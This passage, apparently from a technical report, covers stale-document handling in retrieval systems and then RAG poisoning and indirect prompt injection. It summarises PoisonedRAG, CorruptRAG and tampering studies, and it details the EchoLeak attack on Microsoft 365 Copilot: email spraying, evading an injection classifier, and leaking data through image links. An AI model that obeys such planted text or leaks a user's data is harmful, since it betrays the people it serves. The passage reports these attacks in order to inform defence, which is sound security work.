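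### A re-ranker that favours recent documents

A system can also try to remove outdated documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four documents closest in meaning to the question and gives each of them a score made up of three parts:

$$\text{score}=\frac{m+r}{2}+\frac{u}{10}$$

Here m is the similarity between document and question, and r is the document's year, scaled so that the oldest year in the index is 0 and the newest is 1. The value of u is 1 if the text states that it replaces something earlier, and 0 otherwise.

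The effect of a page's year depends on the other years in the index. Suppose the shop's 2023 article has a similarity of 0.90 and a new returns page from 2026 has 0.80. If these are the oldest and newest years in the index, the article scores 0.45 and the new page 0.90. But if the shop has also kept a page from 2000, r for 2023 rises to 0.88 and the article scores 0.892, less than 0.01 behind the new page. This term does not separate two pages from the same year, even if the rule changed between them.

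For each question, the index contained one current and two outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues seem to have counted poisoned answers as a share of all the questions here, including those a model would have got wrong without documents, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier poisoning rates. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered this share by between 4.6 and 10.0 percentage points:

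| Subject and model | Search by similarity | With re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The improvement for Qwen in medicine was not statistically significant, and the share stayed above half in every case. Models almost always followed a current document when they received one, so the re-ranker probably often chose a different document. The realistic index evidently made the choice much harder than it had been in an earlier, idealised test. In that test, simply preferring the newest document reduced the errors to zero, from 16 of 66 for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for a Claude model.

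The re-ranker also depends on accurate dates. When the documents had none, three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and one became slightly worse, but all of these changes could be due to chance. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document, so it did worse than search by similarity alone. An operator could cause such errors without noticing, for example by moving old files to a new server and resetting their dates to the date of the move.

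## Methods for keeping retrieved answers current

A system can keep outdated text out of an answer by re-ranking documents to favour recent ones, by searching the live web and showing the model the date of each result, or by keeping a record of which statements are still true. These methods rely on different dates, and a date that works well for one can cause errors in another.

### Live search with dated results

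*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshPrompt, an early method for keeping answers current. It sends the user's question to Google unchanged and collects the results, including Google's answer box and related questions. For each result, it lists the source, date, title and a short extract from the page. The newest results come last, closest to the question at the end of the prompt. Five worked examples at the start show the model how to get from such a list to the most up-to-date answer.

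Vu and colleagues tested FreshPrompt on FreshQA, their set of 500 questions whose answers they update regularly. Some answers never change, some change every few years and some change within a year. A quarter of the questions contain a false premise. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, a reply counted as correct only if every claim in it was true and up to date. In April 2023, GPT-4 scored 28.6 percent on its own and 75.6 percent with FreshPrompt. On questions whose answers change within a year, its score rose from 12.0 to 59.2 percent.

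The dates contributed little to this gain. With snippets alone, GPT-4 scored 74.8 percent when the newest came last, 74.0 when the results were in Google's order and 72.4 when they were in random order. Adding the source, date and title to each snippet raised the score to 75.6. Switching from Google's order to newest-last added four correct answers, and including these details added another four. The number of results mattered far more, since GPT-4 scored 61.4 percent with one result and 77.6 with fifteen.

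FreshQA has become easier to answer from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that, without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3 percent on a recent version of FreshQA but only 20.5 percent on newly written questions about the news. A high FreshQA score therefore no longer shows that a system finds and uses current pages.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions from FreshQA and two harder sets. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 48.6 percent correctly without search and 70.1 percent with it. On the FreshQA questions alone, search raised its score from 69.4 to 85.7 percent.

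Hu and colleagues traced the remaining errors by first checking whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only the correct pages and, if it succeeded, ran it again with the other search results added. In the two best systems, the most common problem was that the model answered correctly from the correct pages alone but failed when the other results were included. Better search would not fix these errors, although the choice of search tool still matters. GPT-5.4 did much worse with outside search tools than with OpenAI's own, and *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) reports that built-in search was the most accurate on FreshQA for all five models it covers.

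### Results that the model never opens

A search result can lead to the current answer without stating it in the snippet. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, and stated the date in every prompt. In one case, the date was 8 August 2026 and the question was whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site.

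With its built-in search, Luna opened no page in 53.6 percent of cases. Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-model setups the same saved search results, which always included a page with the current fact. In this test, 6.4 percent of answers were outdated when the model opened no page (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3 percent when it opened and cited a page (8 of 632). Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models, because the weakest, Qwen3-8B, also answered from snippets most often.

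A more direct test used 50 claims about sports. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right page among the results, and none when Walters and colleagues put the same page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B still made 8 errors in 49 answers with the page in the prompt, down from 16 in 49. An operator who relies on live search should therefore check that the assistant opens pages, although opening them makes answers slower and more expensive.

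### Adding recency to the score

An operator with a private document store can build the preference for new text into the ranking. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, proposes this score for a document d and a question q:

$$\text{score}(q,d,t)=\alpha\cos(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.5^{\,a(t)/h}$$

The cosine measures the similarity of the two embeddings, and a(t) is the age in days of a document dated t. The half-life h is the number of days it takes the recency part to fall by half. The weight α determines how much similarity counts. Grofsky's default values are 0.7 for α and 14 days for h.

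Suppose the shop has just published a new version of its returns rule, and its similarity to the customer's question is 0.78. The previous version is 28 days old and slightly more similar, at 0.82. Two half-lives have passed, so its recency is 0.25.

$$\text{new: }\;0.7\times0.78+0.3\times1=0.846$$

$$\text{old: }\;0.7\times0.82+0.3\times0.25=0.649$$

The new version correctly ranks higher. But suppose another customer asks about a warranty rule that the shop wrote 140 days ago and still applies. The rule's similarity to the question is 0.90, while that of today's announcement about something else is 0.60.

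$$\text{valid rule: }\;0.7\times0.90+0.3\times0.5^{10}\approx0.63$$

$$\text{irrelevant page: }\;0.7\times0.60+0.3\times1=0.72$$

The irrelevant page now ranks higher. At these settings, a page from today can outrank a very old one whose similarity is up to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, higher. That is a large margin, given that the standard deviation of similarity among the relevant documents in one of Grofsky's collections was only 0.06 to 0.10 on each topic.

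A longer half-life helps the warranty rule but can let an outdated page outrank its replacement. At 81 days, the warranty rule just beats the irrelevant page, and the new returns page still beats the one from 28 days ago. But if the shop had written the old returns page only a week before replacing it, that page would score 0.857 and beat the new one. With the 14-day half-life, it would score 0.786 and lose. The right setting depends on how long each rule lasts, which differs from page to page. The steep decay in HoH illustrates the same difficulty because it removed many current documents along with outdated ones.

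### What the tests of recency ranking show

Grofsky's most informative test used 4,500 public descriptions of software vulnerabilities and five queries, such as one for the latest buffer overflow vulnerabilities. A ranking succeeded if the newest relevant description appeared in the top ten.

| Ranking | Queries that succeeded | Share of the top ten that was relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 0 of 5 | 84% |
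| The 50 most similar, newest first | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| Recency score, α = 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 76% |
| Recency score, α = 0.3 | 3 of 5 | 68% |

With more weight on recency, retrieval returned more of the newest descriptions but also more irrelevant ones. Grofsky chose the best setting after seeing the results for the same five queries, so that setting may do worse on other queries.

A search also has to account for recency early. The newest relevant description was among the 50 most similar for only one of the five queries, so a re-ranker that received only those 50 could not have found the newest description for the other four. The newest one on privilege escalation ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and even the stronger recency weight raised it only to 104th. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that their re-ranker is "not uniformly safe".

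The settings did not carry over between collections. On a log of 849,579 computer logons and logoffs, the default values failed on both queries, while an α of 0.3 and a half-life of three days succeeded on both. Those entries had almost identical text, so the task was little more than sorting by date. Retrieval from a third collection of synthetic logs scored perfectly on three queries for much the same reason, as Grofsky acknowledges.

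The newest relevant text may also not answer the question. Hu and colleagues point out that in HoH and a similar benchmark, almost every misleading document is older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. They added newer pages that answered a slightly different question. One example asked who had the most Album of the Year wins. An outdated page had Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea tied with four, and a 2026 page answered the narrower question of which artist had the most, naming Taylor Swift.

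In this test, GPT-5.4-mini scored as follows, with and without a re-ranker that combined similarity and date:

| Added to the correct pages | Without re-ranker | With re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.8% | not tested |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 54.9% |
| The same, with false claims and visible web addresses | 43.1% | 40.3% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 33.3% |

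The re-ranker made every result slightly worse. It sometimes helped two other models, but never brought their scores close to those they achieved when given only the correct pages.

For a question about a past date, Grofsky's system uses a filter to keep only documents dated on or before that date. The filter passed all three of its tests, but they confirm only that it works as programmed. It could still mislead the customer who bought his coat on 20 August, because it would keep a 15 August announcement of a rule that was not yet in force when he bought it.

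### A ledger with two kinds of time

A validity record solves this by storing when a rule starts and ends. Databases that do this often have two time axes, one for when a fact held in the world and one for when the system learned it. Suppose the employee did not enter the new returns rule until 5 September. The ledger would then contain:

| Return period | In force from | In force until | Entered |
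|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1 March 2023 | 1 September | 1 March 2023, with the end date added on 5 September |
| 30 days | 1 September | no end date | 5 September |

The first axis shows that the 30-day rule was in force on 3 September. The second shows that the system still had only the 60-day rule that day, which explains why the assistant told a customer she had 60 days. With only one date per rule, the shop could not tell whether the assistant had ignored the new rule or never received it.

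Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, traces this separation to database research from 1985 and applies it to the memory of AI agents in a system called MemStrata. When a statement arrives, a language model tries to turn it into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the return period", "is" and "30 days". If a current entry has the same subject and relation but a different object, the software adds an end date to that entry and links it to the new one. Searches return only current entries, but the old ones stay in the ledger.

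Embedding similarity could not reliably distinguish contradictory statements from repeated ones. Yadav compared 98 labelled pairs of statements and found that contradictory statements had an average similarity of 0.81, about the same as statements that repeated each other (0.80). Changing one number in a sentence often alters its embedding less than rephrasing the whole sentence.

Yadav tested MemStrata on pairs of statements about software that differed in a single value, and measured how often the model gave the old value:

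| What changed | Ordinary retrieval, model may decline to answer | Ordinary retrieval, model must answer | MemStrata, model must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and similar details | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| Version numbers | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 30% | 35% | 0% |

When ordinary retrieval had to produce an answer, it gave the old value 15 to 40 percent of the time, while MemStrata almost never did. Version numbers were easier, probably because a model can treat the higher number as newer. When Yadav switched off the rule that retires old entries, average accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.33, almost the same as for ordinary retrieval, so the rule accounts for the difference.

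These figures come from the developer's own draft paper, which used one small model with 7 billion parameters and 20 to 30 pairs of each kind. The comparison also favours MemStrata. Yadav removed every word that could show which statement was newer, so the model in the ordinary system could only guess, while MemStrata used the order the statements arrived in. A fairer test would have given the ordinary system each statement's arrival time.

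The tests also used arrival order in place of the dates on which facts changed, and so had only one time axis. Yadav leaves real dates and questions about the past for future work. Both are worth adding, because the large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested used a stated end date almost perfectly.

The main practical difficulty is extracting facts from ordinary writing. MemStrata correctly matched 97 percent of the pairs about function names and similar details, but only about 44 percent when the facts appeared in free prose. Its accuracy on the prose was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for retrieval with a reranker. Yadav considers that test flawed and left it out of the main results, but a shop's help pages probably resemble the prose more than the templates.

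### When the ledger retires the wrong fact

The rule assumes that each subject and relation has one value at a time. Suppose the ledger contains "the shop accepts returns at the Leeds branch" and the employee adds "the shop accepts returns at the York branch". If the language model extracts the same subject and relation from both sentences, the software retires the Leeds entry, although both branches accept returns. Yadav instructs the model to extract only values that could change, but a branch is such a value. A safer design would mark which relations can have several values and keep their existing entries when new ones are added.

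The 60-day returns rule still applies to coats bought in August, but the ledger marks it as retired. A customer with an August receipt would get the wrong answer unless the software searched by purchase date or the employee included that date in each rule's subject.

Adding an old document late can reverse a correct update. If the employee imports an archive of old help articles in October, the 60-day rule arrives after the 30-day rule, and a system that goes by arrival order would retire the current 30-day rule. Ordering the rules by the date they took effect would prevent this, if the archive includes that date.

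A false update is worse. Suppose the shop's forum feeds into the ledger and the fraudster posts that the return period is now 365 days. If the model extracts the same subject and relation as in the true rule, the software retires the true rule and later searches return only the false one. Ordinary retrieval might have returned both, and the model could then have detected the conflict. MemStrata keeps the retired entry, so the shop can restore it, but only after someone notices the error. The shop could also let only certain sources retire an entry, but it would have to decide which sources to trust.

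### False dates

A preference for new text helps anyone who can control a page's date, and website owners already use this to rise in search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, note that even correcting a typo can reset a page's "last updated" date.

With Grofsky's default values, a fraudster's forum post from today with a similarity of 0.60 would score 0.72. Even with its true date, it would rank above the 140-day-old warranty rule, as the irrelevant announcement did. After two weeks, the post's score would fall to 0.57 and the genuine rule would rank higher again, unless the fraudster edited the post and the system treated it as new.

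Rerankers that use a language model may favour newer text even without instructions to do so. Fang and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, rank 100 passages by relevance alone. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the models rank them again. The dates rose by one year per rank, from 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the one in last.

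All seven models moved newer-looking passages up. The average date of the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places. A complete reversal of the list would have raised the average by 90 years, so relevance still largely determined the order. The measure also exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling that brought in other passages would have raised the average. Repeating the test with the same date on every passage would show how much of the change the dates caused.

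A second test used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues added a 1980 date to the passage a model had preferred and a 2025 date to the other. On average, Qwen2.5-72B then switched its preference in 8.9 percent of pairs and Llama-3-8B in 25.2 percent. Larger models were generally less affected. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

Dates can also influence the model that writes the answer. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 7.3 points. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) also reports that assigned dates can redirect answers. Some false claims in Hu and colleagues' harder tests were outdated statements with a new publication date, imitating websites that republish old news to attract readers.

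An operator can limit the effect of misleading page dates by having the software ignore them and record when it first received each passage. If the software also compares new text with what it already has, it can avoid treating an old page as new after a typo correction. But ranking by first-received date would still favour a false claim that a fraudster has just posted for the first time.

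## How planted text is retrieved and changes the answer

The fraudster's forum post with the false notice about one-year refunds is corpus poisoning, and the one ordering the model to collect card numbers is indirect prompt injection. In both attacks, the retriever must return his text before the model can read it.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to be able to write to a source that the system collects, but doesn't need access to the model or the chat. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to plant text. If the system collects text from the internet, the attacker can edit Wikipedia, post fake news or put up a website. If it searches a company's documents, the attacker can be an employee. The paper cites a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents.

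Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and described further ways to get a planted instruction to a model. An attacker can email the instruction to an assistant that reads its user's messages, place it in published code that a programming assistant reads, or trick a user into pasting it in. The researchers found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the text was invisible to human visitors.

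An attacker who plants false evidence has to anticipate a question and choose a false answer to it. Researchers call the attack black-box if the attacker has no access to the retriever, and white-box if the attacker can inspect its parameters, for example because its developer has published them. A planted instruction can be less specific, because an order such as the one to collect card numbers can work with any question for which the retriever returns the post. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker may only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. In their tests, a model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support the planted text.

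An instruction can also do more damage than a false passage, which mainly affects answers on its own subject. It can make the model recommend a fraudulent website or misreport what other documents contain. If the application can read and send email, an instruction could make it leak the user's data and forward the instruction to other people.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't read the document store or query the model. He chooses M target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a false target answer Rᵢ for each. The attack success rate is the share of these questions for which the system gives his answer:

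$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\mathcal{E}_k(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is the original store, Γ is the set of planted texts, and ℰₖ returns the top k passages from the two combined. The bracket equals 1 if the answer matches the target and 0 otherwise.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this formula. The retrieval condition requires a planted text to rank in the top k for its target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the target answer when it reads the planted text alone. They expect a text that meets the generation condition to be more likely, but not certain, to produce that answer when the model reads it with other passages.

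*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), which describes an attack on whole topics, reports the two steps separately. In one test, retrieval of the planted text succeeded in 88.7 percent of cases, and the attack then changed the answer in 46.5 percent of those. The overall success rate is the product:

$$0.887\times0.465\approx0.413$$

PoisonedRAG did much better than this. Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate a false answer to each of the 300 questions and planted five texts per question. The retriever returned the top five passages. The table gives the black-box success rates for five of the eight models.

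| Collection | Texts in the store | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% | 92% | 97% | 88% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% | 89% | 96% | 89% |

Access to the retriever's parameters hardly helped the attacker, with white-box success rates of 97, 94 and 90 percent for PaLM 2, a Google model. A large store gave little protection either, since a planted text only has to resemble the question more closely than the other passages do. When Zou and colleagues repeated the black-box test on 21 million passages from the December 2018 Wikipedia, which the original RAG system used, the success rates were 94 to 100 percent.

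An operator who tested the system with ordinary questions probably wouldn't notice the attack. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attack didn't target, the planted texts affected retrieval for 0.3 percent of them and changed none of the answers.

The success rates are slightly too high because the software counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the response. When Zou and colleagues checked the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 percent.

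They also tried simpler attacks with PaLM 2, and the results show that both conditions matter. In the table, "retrieved" is the share of planted texts that reached the top five.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: retrieved | Success | HotpotQA: retrieved | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the question, makes no claim | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Makes the false claim, with no help in ranking | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
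| Instructs the model to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

On HotpotQA, a plain false claim worked as well as the full attack. HotpotQA questions are often long and specific, so few other passages in the store may resemble them as closely as a text on exactly that subject. A fraudster may therefore need no technical skill to write about a question that few other pages cover and have the text retrieved.

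### Five planted passages in a top five

On Natural Questions, the retriever returned an average of 4.8 of the five planted texts (96 percent), which left room for only 0.2 other passages. The model therefore rarely saw a correct passage, so the 97 percent success rate mostly measures how a model answers when almost everything it reads supports the same false claim.

If an attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves k passages, where k is more than five, the planted texts make up at most 5/k of them. That limit is half at k = 10, a quarter at k = 20 (the default maximum in OpenAI's file search tool) and a tenth at k = 50. On HotpotQA, the black-box attack still succeeded for 41 percent of questions at k = 50. An attacker can also plant more texts to raise their share.

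The five planted passages can still dominate at k = 50 because most of the other 45 may not answer the question at all. If the store contains c passages with the correct answer, the model reads at most c of them, however large k becomes. When c is 1, the model reads five planted passages and at most one correct passage, whether the system retrieves ten passages or fifty.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the effect of c by adding correct texts to each store, in a medium and a large expansion. With the original Natural Questions store and no attack, the top five usually included only one correct text. They ran 13 attacks with GPT-4o-mini, and the table shows the success rates of black-box PoisonedRAG and a version of CorruptRAG. CorruptRAG, introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented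 Generation* (2025), plants only one text per question.

| Collection and attack | Original store | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions, CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA, CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS MARCO, CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

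Correct texts pushed planted texts out of the top five and contradicted those that remained. Retrieving more passages from the expanded stores brought in more planted texts, but it didn't make PoisonedRAG more successful, because it also brought in more correct texts. It did make CorruptRAG more successful in the medium expansion of Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute CorruptRAG's strength to its design, which gives each planted text as much influence as possible.

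This matters because an attacker may not be able to plant five texts. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) calls attacks that need a majority of the retrieved passages impractical, since planting and maintaining so many texts takes too much effort. That is plausible for Wikipedia, where other editors may remove the texts, but writing five posts on a shop's forum takes almost no effort. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also describes an attack that uses a single document, which sets out a complete chain of evidence and sounds authoritative.

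A firm's document store probably resembles the original collections more than the expanded ones, because usually only one page states each rule. The shop could protect its 30-day rule against forum posts by repeating it on ten pages. But when the rule next changed, the employee would have to update all ten, and any outdated page she missed would contradict the new rule.

### Why a model obeys text it retrieves

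A language model receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens and computes each new token from all of it. The application's software can identify which part came from the forum, but nothing in the model's computation prevents a sentence from the forum from having the same effect as one from the developer. Developers can put markers around each part and train the model to treat the parts differently. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in retrieved text, but it can still do so.

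Databases can keep data separate from instructions. A program can send a database a command with a blank in it and send the customer's text separately. The database fills the blank with the text but never executes it. Greshake and colleagues argue that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions in language models, so that processing untrusted text is like running arbitrary code.

A model can't solve the problem by ignoring every instruction it retrieves. The shop's returns page may tell customers to enclose the receipt and send the parcel within 30 days, and the assistant should pass these instructions on without trying to follow them. It has to work out from the wording and surrounding text who should follow each instruction, and the fraudster controls the wording of his post.

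Zou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested planted instructions that told the model which answer to give to a particular question. This allows a direct comparison with false evidence, and the two studies found opposite results on Natural Questions:

| Study and model | False evidence (PoisonedRAG) | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, PaLM 2 | 97% | 62% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 94% |

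Retrieval explains part of the reversal, because the instructions reached the top five more often in the second study. PaLM 2 was no longer available, and Zhang and colleagues think the change of model probably explains the lower rate for PoisonedRAG. GPT-4o-mini may have been less likely than PaLM 2 to repeat false evidence and more likely to follow instructions. If so, improving a model's ability to follow instructions may also make planted instructions more effective.

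Planted instructions, like false evidence, must be retrieved to affect the answer. When the Natural Questions store was expanded, the success rate of the white-box instruction attack fell from 97 percent to 14 percent and then to 10 percent.

### Questions the attacker did not foresee

In laboratory tests, the attacker usually knows the exact wording of the question, but real customers phrase the same question in many ways. To measure the effect of rewording, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five times and kept the planted texts the same. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97 to 87 percent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 93 percent on HotpotQA and from 91 to 79 percent on MS MARCO. Zhang and colleagues found a success rate of 62 percent on Natural Questions both before and after rewording.

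Other attacks gave similar results. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which targets coding assistants, the attack succeeded on 79 of 85 tasks with the original wording and 78 with new wording. The new wording lowered the average similarity between the request and the planted text from 0.77 to 0.72, but every planted text stayed in the top three results because embeddings can match different wordings.

Conversations and agents change the query more. Zhang and colleagues built a system that rewrites each question using the conversation so far, and the attacks worked less well against it. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against an agent that writes its own search queries and can search repeatedly. The attack succeeded for 72 percent of questions on Natural Questions, 58 percent on HotpotQA and 52 percent on MS MARCO, well below its rates with a single search.

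In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FLARE, which searches only when the model's draft contains improbable words, strongly resisted the attacks because it often skipped retrieval. Skipping retrieval protects answers that the model can give from parametric memory. It would protect the shop less, since questions about the shop's own rules need a search.

An attacker can also target a whole subject instead of a single question. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 go beyond a fixed list of questions or records. The attack in *Poisoning the Neighborhood* is of this kind, and it succeeded 41 percent of the time in a test with a limit of 40 planted documents, a Wikipedia store of 500,000 entries and Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. This rate is lower than most of PoisonedRAG's, but the attacker doesn't have to predict what each user will ask.

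### Splitting and reranking

Many poisoning tests used short texts that the software could store whole. *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks work only under this condition, and warns that operators who test their systems with those attacks may overestimate their security. If an attacker adds a false statement to a long article, the software may split the statement in two or combine it with unrelated text.

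Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared a simple system with one that splits documents and then reranks the passages. With GPT-4o, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 88 percent in the simple system to 13 percent in the reranking system on Natural Questions, from 88 to 17 percent on HotpotQA, and from 85 to 15 percent on MS MARCO. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for the reranking system that succeeded for 89 to 92 percent of questions.

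These numbers should be read with some caution. In the simple system, 33 percent of GPT-4o's responses on Natural Questions contained the correct answer and 88 percent contained the attacker's, so at least a fifth must have contained both. A user who sees both answers may not be misled. Nie and colleagues also used passages of 128 to 512 characters, much shorter than those in most products. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* gives defaults of up to 500 tokens for Google Agent Search and 1,024 for Google RAG Engine, and a token is often several characters long.

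Splitting documents into passages of ordinary size probably offers little protection by itself. Zou and colleagues give the combined length of the planted texts for a question as a few hundred tokens, so each text would usually fit into one passage. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, the attack still succeeded 41.3 percent of the time with splitting. Some of the planted documents were long enough to be split, but the most important ones generally fitted into one passage. The large drop Nie and colleagues found may therefore come mainly from the reranker or from their very short passages, and an attacker who prepares for both can apparently avoid it.

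### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues also compared ten language models on the original Natural Questions store. All were substantially vulnerable, but Claude resisted the attacks much better than the others, especially attempts to plant a specific answer. They conclude that developers can train models to withstand misleading context.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report average attack success rates of 61.8 percent against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5. Their attack disguises planted documents among harmless text, so the figures can't be compared with those for PoisonedRAG to show whether models have improved. Both are small models, and larger ones may resist the attack better, but a shop might well choose a small model for its assistant because it costs less.

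Most of these tests also make planted text easier to resist than it would be in a firm's own system, because they ask about public facts. A model that learned the right answer in training can detect that a passage contradicts it. When asked about the shop's return period, the model can compare the false notice only with the other retrieved passages.

### Tampering after retrieval

An attacker who has broken into a cache or the software between the retriever and the model can alter genuine passages after the retriever has selected them, so he doesn't need to get planted text retrieved. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) simulated this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, three retrieved passages per question and 37 different questions. Software changed names or numbers in the passages, or inserted a "not" or "never".

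The table shows how often the model lost a correct answer, repeated a false detail from an altered passage, or declined to answer. The first column of percentages covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered passages.

| Passages altered | Correct answer lost | False detail repeated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
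| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Altering one passage out of three made the model lose more than a third of its correct answers, but it repeated false details much less often. Many of the lost answers became refusals, which would help an attacker who wants to make the assistant useless, but not one who wants customers to believe in a one-year refund. Of the responses that did repeat a false detail, 57.6 percent also declined to commit to an answer.

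The model repeated changed names and numbers in 15.2 percent of cases but repeated inserted negations in only 1.1 percent. The second figure may be too low because negations were harder to detect automatically. The simple edits also sometimes left obvious contradictions, such as an Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", which a careful attacker would avoid.

The rise from one row to the next is also uncertain because the software could alter a passage only if it found a suitable word, so the rows cover different mixtures of questions. The 72.0 percent figure has a confidence interval of about 52 to 92 percent. Because of a programming error, an earlier version of the study had no proper test with unaltered passages, and Fasolino withdrew several of its claims, including a ranking of the three kinds of edit.

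Fasolino instructed the model to answer only from the context. When the model was given no passages and allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7 percent of the questions correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages and the usual prompt, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. An instruction meant to keep outdated knowledge from training out of the answers can therefore also stop the model from correcting a passage it could have recognised as false.

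## Injection through retrieved sources in products in use

Most of the attacks described so far ran in systems that researchers had built for testing, but planted text can also steer commercial products. A security firm demonstrated this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, and OpenAI with its own browser agent. Outsiders have also put instructions for AI systems on public web pages and in marketing links. These are real attempts, but counting them doesn't show how often an assistant followed the instructions.

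### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using her mailbox, files, Teams chats and her firm's internal sites. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with internal documents. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, used this to build EchoLeak, an attack that needed one email and no click from the recipient. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

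The researchers couldn't know what the employee would ask Copilot, so they wrote a long email with many sections. Each section began as a guide to a common subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and then repeated the same instructions. If Copilot split the email into passages, one of them would probably match her question. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". The team had considered replacing letters with symbols, which can change a text's embedding considerably while a language model can still read it. However, plain headings were enough for Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

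Microsoft used a classifier to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by phrasing the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, that the classifier would have flagged an explicit command to ignore previous instructions.

Following the email's instructions, Copilot picked the most sensitive information in its context and added it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, because a browser loads images without a click. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The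 request therefore carried the sensitive information through that service to the attacker.

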